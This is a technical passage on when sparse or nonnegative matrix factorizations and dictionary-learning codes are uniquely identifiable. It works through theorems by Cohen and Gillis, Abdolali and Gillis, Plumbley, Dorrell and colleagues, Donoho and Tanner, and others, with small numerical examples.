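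Hoyer tested this on 3 × 3 images built from ten features: six single bars, each a row or a column, and four double bars, each two pixels wide. With ten atoms, the method found all ten features. Plain NMF found all six single bars when it had six atoms, but not when it had ten. A double bar is the sum of two single bars, so six single-bar atoms already fit the data exactly, and adding double-bar atoms can't reduce the squared error. Adding them does reduce the sparsity penalty, because a double bar needs a code of 1 on its own atom but about 0.71 on each of two single-bar atoms, or 1.41 in total.

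This penalty has no uniqueness theorem and can favor the wrong atoms. By the triangle inequality, atoms of length one need codes that sum to at least ‖x‖ to build a sample x, and the sum equals ‖x‖ only if x is a multiple of a single atom. For the samples (2, 1) and (1, 2), the codes sum to 6 in total if the atoms are the two axes, but only to 4.47 if the atoms point along the samples themselves. Among exact factorizations with two atoms, the penalty is therefore lowest when each sample is a multiple of one atom, even if the samples are really mixtures of the true atoms.

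Hoyer later proposed a measure that lets users set the sparseness of a vector directly. For a vector x with n entries, it is (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖)/(√n − 1), where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. It equals 0 when all entries have the same size and 1 when only one is nonzero. This gives more control than λ, but it also came without a uniqueness theorem.

Gillis's preprocessing method makes the data sparser before factorizing them, and in this example it selects the opposite solution. Subtracting half of each sample from the other gives (1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5). The only two-atom NMF of these vectors has the axes as atoms, so the method returns the axes for the original samples too. Hoyer's penalty favors the innermost possible atoms, which make the codes sparse, while the preprocessing favors the outermost atoms, which are themselves sparse. For exact data of rank three, Gillis shows how the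 preprocessing can lead to an NMF problem with only finitely many solutions.

### How many samples determine a hyperplane

Uniqueness theorems usually assume a limit on the number of nonzero entries in each code instead of a penalty on large codes. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (Cohen and Gillis, 2018) considers codes with at most k nonzero entries of either sign, where k < r and X has rank r. If a sample doesn't contain atom j, it lies in the hyperplane spanned by the other r − 1 atoms. These r hyperplanes determine the atoms, because any r − 1 of them meet in a line that contains one atom.

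Suppose N samples lie in one of these hyperplanes, and any r − 1 of them are linearly independent. Suppose also that a rival solution doesn't include this hyperplane. Each of the rival's r hyperplanes can contain at most r − 2 of the N samples, since r − 1 of them would determine the original hyperplane. If we count how many of the N samples each rival hyperplane contains, the counts therefore add up to at most r(r − 2). But every code has at least r − k zeros, so each sample must lie in at least r − k of the rival's hyperplanes. This is impossible if

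N ≥ ⌊r(r − 2)/(r − k)⌋ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down. If every hyperplane contains that many samples, the factorization is essentially unique.

With ten atoms, each hyperplane needs 81 samples if codes may have up to nine nonzero entries, but only 17 if they may have up to five. With a limit of five, the condition requires at least 34 samples in total, whereas an earlier theorem by Aharon and colleagues required about 1,500.

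For three atoms and k = 2, the formula gives four samples per plane, and three can be too few. In the triangle picture, if we extend the sides of two triangles into full lines, the three lines from one cross the three lines from the other at nine points. If there is a sample at each crossing, every line contains three samples, and both triangles give every sample a code with a zero. Cohen and Gillis used this example to refute a published claim that r samples per hyperplane always suffice. They add that random samples would almost never line up this way. Nine samples can be enough if four are on one line, three on another and two on the last, because each line we identify makes the remaining ones easier to find.

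### What nonnegativity adds to the count

These coincidences cannot occur if the codes must also be nonnegative. Suppose r − 1 linearly independent samples lie in one of the true hyperplanes, and another sample is a blend of them with positive weights. In any rival solution, the blend's code has a zero for some atom. That code is the same blend of the other samples' codes, and positive multiples of nonnegative numbers sum to zero only if all the numbers are zero. So none of the r − 1 samples uses that atom, and they all lie in one of the rival's hyperplanes. Since r − 1 independent samples determine a hyperplane, the rival's hyperplane must be the original one.

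With nonnegative codes, r well-placed samples per hyperplane are therefore enough. For ten atoms and codes with at least one zero, that is 10 samples per hyperplane instead of 81. The argument fails for signed codes because entries such as 1 and −1 can cancel. However, nonnegativity mainly helps when the samples are arranged unluckily. If they are random, r per hyperplane are usually enough for signed codes too.

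### Finding the facets

Both counts assume that every code contains a zero. Real data often include samples that contain every atom, and Abdolali and Gillis (2020), in *Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization*, allow for these. Their codes are nonnegative and sum to one, so the samples lie in the convex hull of the atoms. Let d be the rank of X. The facet-based condition holds if, for some number s ≥ d:

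- every atom is a corner of the atoms' convex hull;
- every facet of that hull contains at least s distinct samples, and these samples span the facet;
- every other facet of the samples' own convex hull contains fewer than s distinct samples.

Abdolali and Gillis prove that only one factorization of X can meet this condition. Other polytopes enclose the samples, but none has enough samples on every facet. So the theorem amounts to a rule for choosing a solution, like the minimum-volume criterion.

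The hexagon from the previous section shows how the two rules differ. At α = 0.7, the codes fail the sufficiently scattered condition (SSC), and minimum volume returns the upside-down triangle. We can add three samples that are equal mixtures of two atoms, one at the midpoint of each side of the true triangle. They lie on the hexagon's existing sides, so the SSC still fails and minimum volume still returns the wrong atoms. But each side of the true triangle then contains three samples, while each side of the upside-down triangle contains two, so the facet-based condition holds with s = 3 and selects the true atoms.

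At α = 0.3, the six original samples satisfy the SSC but not the facet-based condition, because each side of the true triangle has only two of them. If three more samples lay at the midpoints of the hexagon's other three sides, counting would select the upside-down triangle, while minimum volume would select the correct one. Samples that lack an atom always lie on a facet, but these extra samples contain all three atoms, so they would line up only by coincidence. The counting rule relies on such coincidences being rare.

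To find the facets, Abdolali and Gillis first shift the data so that their average is at the origin. A candidate facet is a set of points where θᵀx = 1 for some vector θ, and all the samples must satisfy θᵀx ≤ 1. The algorithm looks for the θ with the most samples on its facet, excludes that facet and searches again. Once it has enough facets, their intersections give the atoms. For noisy data, it counts samples close to the facet and allows a few outliers beyond it, but penalizes them.

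Each search is a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem with yes-or-no variables. Such problems are NP-hard in general, so the researchers run the solver with a time limit. Their theorem covers only exact data, and they leave a guarantee for noisy data to future work.

One of their experiments uses four atoms at the corners of a square. The atoms are linearly dependent, with rank 3, so the minimum-volume theorem doesn't apply. The researchers generated 200 mixtures, capped each atom's share of a sample, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The table gives the relative error in the dictionary for three values of the cap.

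| Method | Limit 0.8 | Limit 0.7 | Limit 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facet search | 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| Minimum volume | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.485 |
| Successive nonnegative projection | 0.219 | 0.315 | 0.429 |

Successive nonnegative projection selects samples as atoms, so it does badly without pure samples. Minimum volume works well until the limit falls to 0.6, when it finds a smaller shape that still fits the data. The facet search's results hardly change, but the test favors it because most of the generated codes have only one or two large entries. On real hyperspectral images, with settings tuned for each, the facet search does slightly worse than minimum volume on Samson and better on Jasper Ridge.

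### One framework for signed and nonnegative codes

Tatli and Erdogan (2022), in *Polytopic Matrix Factorization*, treat both kinds of code with a single method. The user chooses a polytope that must contain every code, and the method selects the exact factorization with the largest det(HHᵀ), which spreads the codes as widely as the polytope allows. Two of their polytopes describe sparse codes:

- **The ℓ1 ball** contains all codes whose absolute values sum to at most one. Entries may have either sign.
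- **Its nonnegative part** contains the codes in the ball that have no negative entry.

Both polytopes limit the total size of a code's entries, which is a common substitute for counting the nonzero ones, but neither requires any entry to be zero.

The method recovers the true factors if the data are exact, the dictionary has full column rank, and the codes fill the polytope well enough. To meet the last condition, the convex hull of the codes must contain the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the polytope, and the hull's boundary may touch this ellipsoid only where the polytope's boundary does. The ellipsoid plays the same role as the round cone in the SSC.

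The proof for the ℓ1 ball resembles the one for minimum volume. A rival solution has codes AH, which multiplies det(HHᵀ) by (det A)².

1. The new codes must lie in the ℓ1 ball, so qᵀAh ≤ 1 for every old code h and every vector q with entries ±1.
2. The old codes' hull contains the inscribed ball, which has radius 1/√r. Hence Aᵀq has length at most √r for every q.
3. The average of ‖Aᵀq‖² over all these q equals the sum of the squared entries of A. That sum is therefore at most r, which implies |det A| ≤ 1, with equality only if A is orthogonal.
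4. The rule about touching points then forces Aᵀ to turn every vector of ±1 entries into another such vector. An orthogonal matrix with this property can only reorder coordinates and flip their signs.

The ambiguities that remain are the symmetries of the polytope. Flipping the sign of any coordinate preserves the ℓ1 ball, so we cannot tell an atom from its negative. The only linear maps that preserve the nonnegative part of the ball reorder the coordinates. Rotating a regular hexagon by 60° preserves it but mixes two atoms, so Tatli and Erdogan restrict the method to polytopes whose only linear symmetries reorder coordinates or flip their signs. These polytopes can require some entries to be nonnegative while allowing others to take either sign.

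Squires and Ravikumar (2026) describe the same logic more generally in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*. Identifiability depends on which transformations are compatible with both the assumptions about the codes and the assumptions about how the codes produce the data. Here almost any dictionary is allowed, so the restrictions have to come from the assumptions about the codes.

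### When the signed model picks the wrong atoms

Nonnegativity can do more than settle the signs. Suppose there are two atoms and six samples with the codes

(0.7, 0), (0.3, 0), (0, 0.7), (0, 0.3), (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7).

The nonnegative part of the ℓ1 ball is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The six codes form a hexagon that contains the largest ellipse that fits inside the triangle, so the nonnegative model recovers the true atoms.

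If we allow signed codes, the atoms 0.85w₁ + 0.15w₂ and 0.15w₁ + 0.85w₂ fit the same data. The code (0.7, 0) becomes (0.85, −0.15), whose absolute values sum to exactly 1. The code (0.7, 0.3) becomes about (0.79, 0.21), and all six new codes lie in the ℓ1 ball. The new det(HHᵀ) is about twice the old one, so these blended atoms score higher than the true ones under the signed criterion. Four of the six old codes contain a zero, and blending the atoms removes all of these zeros.

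If we replace 0.7 with c and 0.3 with 1 − c, a similar blend does better than the true atoms in the signed model for every c between 1/2 and 1. At c = 1, the samples include both pure codes, and the signed model also recovers the true atoms. For the nonnegative model to recover them, c > 2/3 is enough.

The signed model does badly here because the codes lie only in the nonnegative part of the ℓ1 ball. When the true codes take both signs, it can do better than the nonnegative model. For example, the eight codes (±c, ±(1 − c)) and (±(1 − c), ±c) satisfy the signed condition whenever c exceeds about 0.71, but the nonnegative model can't represent them with the true atoms. So the nonnegativity constraint helps when the true codes are nonnegative, especially if few samples are pure.

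### Sparse signed codes without the ball

A more common approach to signed dictionary learning is to minimize the sum of the codes' absolute values while keeping each atom's length fixed. *Unique Sharp Local Minimum in ℓ1-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning* (2019) gives an example in which the true dictionary is a local minimum of this sum but not the global one, so an optimizer that found the global minimum would return the wrong atoms.

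To address this, Hu and Huang minimize the volume of the dictionary while fixing the sum of absolute codes for each atom across the dataset. They prove that the global solution is the true factorization if the codes are suitably scattered, up to the order and nonzero scaling of the atoms. The signs are therefore undetermined, as they are with the ℓ1 ball. *BLISS* (2026) builds on a theorem of this kind to study linear systems with sparse inputs.

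### What the theorems assume

All of these theorems assume exact data. Hu and Huang's requires a square, invertible dictionary, and the others compare as follows:

| Result | Codes | Number of atoms | Main requirement | Left undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Gillis | either sign, at most k nonzero entries | equal to the rank | ⌊r(r − 2)/(r − k)⌋ + 1 samples per hyperplane, any r − 1 of them independent | order, scale and sign |
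| Abdolali and Gillis | nonnegative, sum to one | may exceed the rank | at least d samples on each true facet, and fewer on any other facet of the data's hull | order |
| Tatli and Erdogan, ℓ1 ball | either sign, absolute values sum to at most one | equal to the rank | hull of the codes contains the inscribed ball | order and sign |
| Tatli and Erdogan, nonnegative part | nonnegative, sum to at most one | equal to the rank | hull of the codes contains the inscribed ellipsoid | order |

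Only the facet-based condition allows linearly dependent atoms, and the codes can then remain ambiguous even though the dictionary is determined.

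## Using independence or an energy penalty instead

The theorems so far depend on where the codes lie in their orthant. We can also remove the ambiguity by assuming that the codes of different atoms vary independently, or by choosing the codes with the smallest total size. Both approaches allow a dictionary with entries of either sign.

Independent component analysis (ICA) treats each row of H, called a source, as repeated draws of a random quantity, and assumes that knowing one source gives no information about the others. Ordinary ICA allows sources of either sign, and typically searches for the outputs with the most extreme value of some statistic, such as how heavy their tails are. Mark Plumbley's nonnegative ICA uses a simpler test, which only checks whether all outputs are nonnegative. It requires the sources to be independent, nonnegative and "well-grounded", which means each has a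 positive chance of falling below any positive number, however small.

### Whitening leaves only a rotation

We can scale each source to have variance one and let its atom absorb the factor. Because independent sources are uncorrelated, the covariance matrix of the data is then WWᵀ. Whitening multiplies every data point by a matrix F, chosen so that v = Fx has the identity matrix as its covariance. Therefore

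(FW)(FW)ᵀ = I,

so FW is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. With five atoms, an arbitrary blending matrix Q has 25 free entries, while a rotation has only 10 free angles. The covariance can't determine those angles, because rotating v leaves its covariance unchanged.

ICA programs usually subtract the mean first. Pehlevan, Mohan and Chklovskii (2017) explain in *Blind nonnegative source separation using biological neural networks* that the mean has to stay here, because without it we couldn't use the fact that the sources are nonnegative.

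Next, we look for a rotation of v that makes every output nonnegative. Let U be the combined effect of mixing, whitening and this rotation, so that the outputs are y = Uh. Plumbley's theorem, from *Conditions for nonnegative independent component analysis* (2002), says that the outputs are nonnegative with probability one exactly when U is a permutation. A permutation obviously keeps them nonnegative. The converse takes three steps:

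1. Suppose U has a negative entry, in row i and column j. Source j has variance one, so it exceeds some positive number c with positive probability.
2. Each of the other sources falls below any small δ with positive probability. By independence, all of this can happen in the same sample. Output i is then at most −|U_ij|c + (r − 1)δ, which is negative if δ is small enough. So U can't have a negative entry.
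3. The inverse of U is its transpose, so U and its inverse are both nonnegative. U can therefore only reorder and rescale, and because its columns have length one, it is a permutation.

In two dimensions, a rotation by an angle θ turns (h₁, h₂) into

(h₁ cos θ + h₂ sin θ, −h₁ sin θ + h₂ cos θ).

The second output is negative whenever h₂/h₁ is less than tan θ. At 5°, for example, the point (2, 0.1) moves to about (2.00, −0.07). If both sources follow the same exponential distribution, a 5° rotation makes the second output negative for about 8% of samples, and a 1° rotation does so for 1.7%. Rotating the other way makes the first output negative for samples near the h₂ axis.

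With many atoms, step 2 relies on very rare samples. If each of ten sources is close to zero 5% of the time, the other nine are all close to zero in about two samples per trillion. The sufficiently scattered condition (SSC) can replace these nearly pure samples, and the sources then need only be uncorrelated, not fully independent. Suppose the sources are uncorrelated in the sample and their codes satisfy the SSC. If all outputs are nonnegative, SSC1 makes the entries of each row of U sum to at least 1, as in the minimum-volume proof. Because U is a rotation, it preserves the length of the all-ones vector e, so the squares of the r row sums add up to r, and each sum must equal 1. SSC2 then makes every row a standard basis vector.

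Pehlevan and colleagues also assume only that the sources are uncorrelated. Rotation doesn't change the inner product between two samples, so they look for nonnegative outputs with the same inner products as the whitened data. They add that such outputs can be unique only if every source is zero in at least one sample.

### Finding the rotation

In *Algorithms for nonnegative independent component analysis*, Plumbley (2003) sets the negative outputs to zero, rotates back, and measures the squared error in rebuilding v. Since rotation preserves lengths, this error equals the sum of the squared negative outputs, so it is zero when no output is negative.

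A method described by Plumbley (2002), in *Non-Negative and Geodesic approaches to Independent Component Analysis*, reduces this error by rotating two outputs at a time:

1. Start with y = v.
2. For each pair of outputs, add up y_i⁺y_j⁻ − y_i⁻y_j⁺ over the samples, where y⁺ keeps the positive values and y⁻ the negative ones. Plumbley compares this sum to a torque.
3. Stop if every torque is close to zero.
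4. Otherwise, take the pair with the largest torque, rotate it by the angle that minimizes the error, and return to step 2.

A sample adds to a pair's torque only if one of the two outputs is positive and the other negative. If both are negative, a small rotation leaves the sample's error unchanged. The stopping rule can therefore stop the method too early. If the whitened data start out entirely negative, every torque is zero and the method stops immediately, even though the error is at its maximum. Checking the error as well as the torques is safer.

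### When independence or zeros are missing

Suppose two independent sources are spread evenly between 1 and 4.46, which gives each a variance of one. No sample has a ratio h₂/h₁ below 1/4.46, so we can rotate the sources by up to 12.6° in either direction without producing a negative output. The method stops at the first angle it reaches in this range. Ordinary ICA can still separate these sources because it uses the shape of their distributions instead of relying on values at or near zero.

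Correlation causes a different problem, because whitening forces the outputs to be uncorrelated even if the sources aren't. Suppose some samples lie on each of the two axes. If the sources have a correlation of 0.2, whitening widens the right angle between the axes to about 101.5°. No rotation can then fit the data into the quarter-plane, so some error remains, which at least reveals the problem. If the correlation is −0.2, the angle shrinks to about 78.5°, and every rotation within an 11.5° range gives zero error, but none recovers the true sources.

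Donoho and Stodden made a related objection to using Plumbley's result for images with movable parts. An arm that is up can't also be down, so its positions are not independent. In the Swimmer images, any two positions of the same limb have a correlation of −1/3. Each limb's codes also have a constant sum, so the covariance matrix of the 16 sources has rank 12, and whitening cannot produce 16 uncorrelated outputs. The shares of materials in a pixel have the same problem because they always sum to one.

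### Charging for activity

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, replace independence with a limit on energy. They wanted to explain why some neurons respond to a single variable while others respond to a mixture. Their model is a linear autoencoder that receives a vector of sources s, turns it into a nonnegative code h and rebuilds s exactly:

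h = Es + c ≥ 0 and s = Wh + b.

Among all such autoencoders, they choose the one that minimizes

average of ‖h‖² + λ(‖E‖² + ‖W‖²),

where ‖E‖² and ‖W‖² are the sums of the squared weights. Each entry of h is the activity of one unit, and there are more units than sources. Dorrell and colleagues call the code modular if each unit follows at most one source.

The energy penalty alone can't produce a modular code. If the code could take either sign, it would need no offset c, and rotating the units would leave all three terms unchanged. Nonnegativity removes this symmetry because each unit then needs an offset large enough to keep its activity from falling below zero.

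After the mean is subtracted from each source, a unit with activity w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + β has an average squared activity equal to the variance of w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ plus β². The smallest allowed β is −min(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂) over the samples. If the two sources reach their lowest values together, the mixed unit's offset is the sum of the offsets that two separate units would need, and the square of that sum is larger than the sum of the squares. Mixing can save energy if the sources never reach their lowest values together.

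Dorrell and colleagues prove that the best code is modular if and only if

(min(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂))² + 2w₁w₂ cov(s₁, s₂) > (w₁ min s₁)² + (w₂ min s₂)²

for all nonzero w₁ and w₂. With more sources, the same inequality includes every source and every pair. It assumes that we have flipped the sign of any source that extends further below its mean than above it. The constant λ doesn't appear, because for a given strength of encoding, a modular code already has the smallest possible weights.

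### A square and a diamond

The table compares the average energy of two separate units, s₁ + 1 and s₂ + 1, with that of two units rotated by 45°, for three distributions of two sources. In the first, the four corners of a square, (±1, ±1), are equally likely. The second has the same corners, but (1, 1) and (−1, −1) each have probability 0.4 and the other two each have probability 0.1. In the third, the four points of a diamond, (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), are equally likely. The weight penalty is the same for both pairs of units.

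| Samples | Correlation | Energy of separate units | Energy of mixed units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, equal corners | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Square, unequal corners | 0.6 | 4 | 6 |
| Diamond | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Both squares satisfy the inequality for every choice of weights, although the sources in the second square are strongly dependent. The diamond's sources are uncorrelated but violate the inequality, because when one is at its minimum the other is always zero. With w₁ = w₂ = 1, the left side is 1 and the right side is 2.

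The condition also has a geometric form. Let F be the matrix with the squares of the sources' minima on the diagonal and minus their covariances elsewhere. If F is positive definite, the equation yᵀF⁻¹y = 1 describes an ellipse, and the code is modular exactly when the convex hull of the samples contains that ellipse. For the first square and the diamond, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1. The circle fits inside the square but not inside the diamond, whose sides come within 0.71 of the center.

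### Which corners have to be present

Dorrell and colleagues add that, however the sources are correlated, the best code is modular whenever the samples include every corner, meaning every combination of the sources' extreme values. However, their formal statement requires this only for each pair of sources, which isn't enough. Let s₁ and s₂ be ±1 independently, and let s₃ = s₁s₂. Every pair of sources then takes all four combinations, but only four of the cube's eight corners occur. Three units that each encode one source use an average energy of 6. Four units that each respond to just one of the four samples use only 4, with weights of the same total size. The proof assumes that all sources can reach their extremes in the same sample, which the pairwise condition doesn't guarantee.

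Mutually exclusive sources also lack a corner. Suppose two sources are each 1 in a fraction p of the samples and 0 otherwise, and are never both 1. Separate units for the two sources together use an average energy of 2p. A third unit with activity 1 − s₁ − s₂, which is active only when both sources are absent, uses 1 − 2p. Once p exceeds 1/4, shifting some of the encoding to this third unit saves energy. Donoho and Stodden's objection therefore also applies to exclusive sources when they are common, but not when both are rare.

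A corner can matter even if it hardly ever occurs, because the theorem requires perfect reconstruction. Dorrell and colleagues tested a square with one corner that had a probability of 1%. When they penalized reconstruction errors heavily, the code was modular. With a smaller penalty, the network made some reconstruction errors and mixed the sources.

The form of the energy penalty also matters. If it penalizes the sum of the activities, as a common sparsity penalty does, instead of the sum of their squares, mixed codes can have exactly the same penalty as modular ones, even when every corner is present.

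Dorrell and colleagues also trained nonlinear networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. In one task, the network saw an image with a single lit pixel and had to report which region the pixel was in and its position within that region. Removing corner combinations from the training data mixed the two variables more than adding correlations that preserved the corners, even when both changes made the variables equally dependent.

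However, the theorem's autoencoder receives the sources themselves, whereas in matrix factorization we see only mixtures of them. The result still holds if the data are a rotation of the sources, because rotation doesn't change the size of the weights. Whitening produces such data when the sources are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Dorrell and colleagues leave other mixtures to future work.

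### As many units as latents

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, study a network that has to undo a nonlinear mixture. A set of hidden variables s, called latents, produces an input x = g(s), and the network learns to predict the input's class. They prove that if the network has exactly as many units as there are latents, each unit recovers one latent up to a positive scale. The theorem makes these assumptions:

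- **Exact capacity.** The number of units equals the number of latents, n. The class probabilities must depend on all n latents, which requires more than n classes.
- **Inputs.** The function g is fixed, continuous and invertible.
- **Network.** A continuous encoder produces the activities, and a linear readout followed by a softmax turns them into class probabilities.
- **Nonnegativity.** Neither the latents nor the activities can be negative.
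- **Distribution.** Within each class, the latents are independent and exponentially distributed. The product of their rates is the same for every class, and all classes are equally common.
- **Training.** The network reaches the global minimum of the classification loss for the whole population, not just for a finite sample.
- **Energy.** The activities' total variance within classes is fixed. Among the solutions that meet all the other requirements, training selects the one with the smallest average ‖h‖².

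The proof first shows that the activities h are linear in the latents s. At the global minimum, the network reproduces the true class probabilities. The log ratio of two of these probabilities is linear in s and, because of the readout, also in h. With exact capacity, this gives h = As for some invertible matrix A. Since the latents can lie anywhere in the nonnegative orthant, including arbitrarily close to its axes, A must have no negative entries for the activities to be nonnegative.

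The energy penalty then removes the mixing. Take a unit with activity a₁s₁ + a₂s₂, and let the latents have means m₁ and m₂ in some class. An exponential variable's standard deviation equals its mean, so the unit's average squared activity in that class is

2a₁²m₁² + 2a₂²m₂² + 2a₁a₂m₁m₂.

The first two terms are twice the unit's variance within the class, and the total variance is fixed. The last term is the extra penalty for mixing, which is zero only if a₁ or a₂ is zero. Each unit therefore depends on a single latent, and because A is invertible, no two units depend on the same one.

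If there are more units than latents, part of the activity can vary without affecting the readout, so the first step no longer guarantees that every unit is linear. If there are fewer units than latents, the best encoder is generally nonlinear. The theorem also applies to the network's own units, not to a dictionary fitted to them afterwards, and overcomplete dictionaries need different optimality conditions.

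### What the synthetic tests found

Zhou and Klindt tested the theorem with five latents and 100 classes, using ten random seeds for each setting. They compared exponential latents with latents on a sphere, and a linear output with a ReLU output, which can't be negative. In every setting, the units' activities were almost perfectly linear in the latents, but the units matched individual latents, rather than mixtures of them, only with exponential latents and a ReLU output. Unlike exponential latents, points on a sphere can have negative coordinates, so switching between the two changes the latents' possible signs as well as their distribution.

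In Zhou and Klindt's experiments, even the successful combination was slow and unreliable. After a million updates, the average correlation between each latent and its matched unit had reached 0.90 in only three of the ten runs. Adding weight decay, which steadily shrinks the network's weights during training, brought all ten above 0.90.

They then relaxed the assumptions one at a time, keeping the weight decay. The reference setting scored 0.994. Giving the latents a correlation of 0.5 within each class lowered the score only to 0.968. Replacing the exponential distribution with a log-normal one lowered it to 0.668, but two other distributions scored at least 0.984. Negative latents lowered the score most. Flipping the sign of each latent with probability 0.1 reduced it to 0.770, and with probability 0.5 to 0.049.

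By contrast, allowing negative activities made little difference. A linear output with weight decay scored 0.968, so nonnegative activities were not necessary in this experiment. Weight decay alone can't explain this result, because rotating a linear output changes neither the predictions nor the total size of the weights. The optimizer, AdamW, may explain it, because it adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so its updates depend on the rotation.

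## Unique nonnegative codes for a known overcomplete dictionary

So far we have had to find the dictionary and the codes together. Suppose now that we know the m × r dictionary W and only want the code h of a data point x = Wh. If the atoms are linearly independent, x has at most one code, even if we allow negative entries. If the dictionary is overcomplete, x has many codes, because we can add any null vector (a nonzero v with Wv = 0) to its code.

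One way to choose among the codes is to look for the one with the fewest nonzero entries. Another is to require nonnegative entries, which sometimes leaves only one code.

### Six atoms in three dimensions

Let the atoms be (1, t, t²) for t = 1, …, 6, and let x = (1, 3, 9). The vector x is the third atom, so the code e₃ = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) reproduces it.

Any nonnegative code h of x must satisfy the three equations Σ h_t = 1, Σ t·h_t = 3 and Σ t²·h_t = 9. So h is a probability distribution on the numbers 1 to 6 with mean 3 and variance 9 − 3² = 0. A distribution with zero variance has all its weight at its mean, so h = e₃.

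With signs allowed, the entries no longer form a distribution, and the argument fails. For example, (1, −3, 3, −1, 0, 0) is a null vector, so

e₃ + c(1, −3, 3, −1, 0, 0)

fits x for every number c. If c is positive, the second entry is negative, and if c is negative, the first one is. The null vectors form a three-dimensional space, so x has a three-dimensional family of signed codes, and only one of them is nonnegative.

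### The sparsest code and the only nonnegative code

The code e₃ is also the sparsest code of x, but that is a separate claim. PlanetMath's *uniqueness of a sparse solution* gives the standard theorem, due to Donoho and Elad. The theorem uses the dictionary's spark, which is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. Every data point has at most one code with k or fewer nonzero entries exactly when k is less than half the spark. In the example, any three atoms are independent and any four are dependent, so the spark is 4 and the theorem guarantees uniqueness only for k = 1.

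The theorem establishes uniqueness only among sparse codes, and finding the sparsest code is NP-hard in general. If x has only one nonnegative code, we don't need to search for the sparsest one, because any method that finds an exact nonnegative fit finds that code.

A vector can have a unique sparsest code but several nonnegative codes. An equal mixture of atoms 2 and 4 gives x = (1, 3, 10), whose unique sparsest code is (0, 1/2, 0, 1/2, 0, 0). But (1/8, 0, 3/4, 0, 1/8, 0) is also a nonnegative code of x, since it has the same mean of 3 and variance of 1. A unique nonnegative code also need not be the sparsest code. Let the atoms be the four unit vectors and (1, 1, 1, 1), and let x = (1, 1, 1, 0). A nonnegative code of x can't use the last two atoms, because their fourth entries are positive and x's is zero. The only nonnegative code is therefore (1, 1, 1, 0, 0), which has three nonzero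 entries, while the signed code (0, 0, 0, −1, 1) has two.

Foucart and Koslicki (2014), in *Sparse Recovery by means of Nonnegative Least Squares*, give a test for uniqueness. Let S be the set of atoms that h uses. The code h is the only nonnegative code exactly when no nonzero null vector v of W is nonnegative everywhere outside S. Any other nonnegative code differs from h by a null vector, which can't be negative where h is zero. Conversely, if such a null vector exists, adding a small multiple of it to h gives another nonnegative code. Uniqueness therefore depends on which atoms are active, not on their amounts. If the active atoms are linearly independent, we can run the test with a linear program that maximises the sum of v's entries outside S, subject to Wv = 0, with those entries nonnegative and their sum at most 1. The maximum is zero exactly when h is unique.

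An l1 penalty on a nonnegative code penalises the sum of its entries. It relies on a weaker claim than uniqueness, that h has the smallest sum among the nonnegative codes. This requires only that every nonzero null vector that is nonnegative outside S have a positive sum. In the six-atom example, the first equation fixes the sum of every code at 1, so minimising the sum cannot single out one code. Foucart and Koslicki prove that the two claims are equivalent whenever the atoms are nonnegative and each sums to one. In their example dictionary, each atom holds the frequencies of short DNA words in one organism. For a particular set of organisms, they check by computer that nonnegativity alone recovers every mixture, while l1 minimisation can fail for signed codes on the same set.

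### Neighborly polytopes

Donoho and Tanner described in 2005 which dictionaries make every sufficiently sparse nonnegative code unique. Suppose the atoms all lie in one flat that misses the origin, as they do in the example, where every atom's first entry is 1. Their convex hull is a polytope, which is called "k-neighborly" if every set of k corners spans a face. If every atom is a corner, all nonnegative codes with at most k nonzero entries are unique exactly when the polytope is k-neighborly. Donoho and Tanner's original theorem adds the origin as a corner and concerns the code with the smallest sum, but when the atoms lie in such a flat, all codes of x have the same sum.

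If the active atoms span a face, some vector a has a zero inner product with each of them and a positive inner product with every other atom. Since aᵀx = 0, no nonnegative code of x can use the other atoms. For x = (1, 3, 9), we can take a = (9, −6, 1), whose inner product with atom t is (t − 3)².

In the example, the polytope is a hexagon whose corners lie on a parabola. Each atom is a corner, so the polytope is 1-neighborly. It isn't 2-neighborly, because only six of the 15 pairs of corners are sides of the hexagon. Atoms 2 and 4 are joined by a diagonal, so their mixture has several codes. A mixture of atoms 3 and 4 has only one code, because (t − 3)(t − 4) is zero at those atoms and positive at the other four.

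More powers of t allow more active atoms. With atoms (1, t, t², …, t²ᵖ), we can choose any p values tᵢ and multiply the squares (t − tᵢ)² to get a polynomial of degree 2p that is zero at the chosen atoms and positive at all others. So 2p + 1 equations determine every nonnegative code with at most p active atoms, however many atoms the dictionary contains. For example, 21 equations are enough for ten active atoms out of a million. Wang, Xu and Tang (2010), in *A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System*, prove that fewer than 2p + 1 equations never suffice, so the threshold on active atoms can't exceed about half the number of equations.

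For these atoms, the spark is 2p + 2, so a signed code with at most p nonzero entries is also unique among codes that sparse. Nonnegativity doesn't raise this limit of p active atoms, but it rules out dense alternatives as well as sparse ones, so we don't have to search for the sparsest code.

### The half-space condition

The atoms so far have had nonnegative entries. With signed atoms, uniqueness can fail for every data point at once. The half-space condition prevents this by requiring some vector u to have a positive inner product with every atom, so that the atoms all lie strictly on one side of a plane through the origin. Bruckstein, Elad and Zibulevsky (2008), in *On the Uniqueness of Nonnegative Sparse Solutions to Underdetermined Systems of Equations*, prove that under this condition a sufficiently sparse nonnegative code is the only nonnegative code for its data point. How sparse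 it must be depends on the dictionary's coherence, a measure of how similar its atoms are. They improve the bound by first transforming the dictionary, for example by multiplying both sides of x = Wh by an invertible matrix, which changes the angles between atoms but not the set of codes.

The condition bounds the codes. Since uᵀx is the sum of the nonnegative terms h_j·uᵀw_j, no entry h_j can exceed uᵀx / uᵀw_j.

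Wang and colleagues show that uniqueness is impossible if no such u exists. In that case, the origin is a weighted average of the atoms, so the weights form a nonnegative null vector. Adding any positive multiple of this vector to a nonnegative code gives another nonnegative code for the same data point. No data point therefore has a unique nonnegative code, even if it consists of a single atom.

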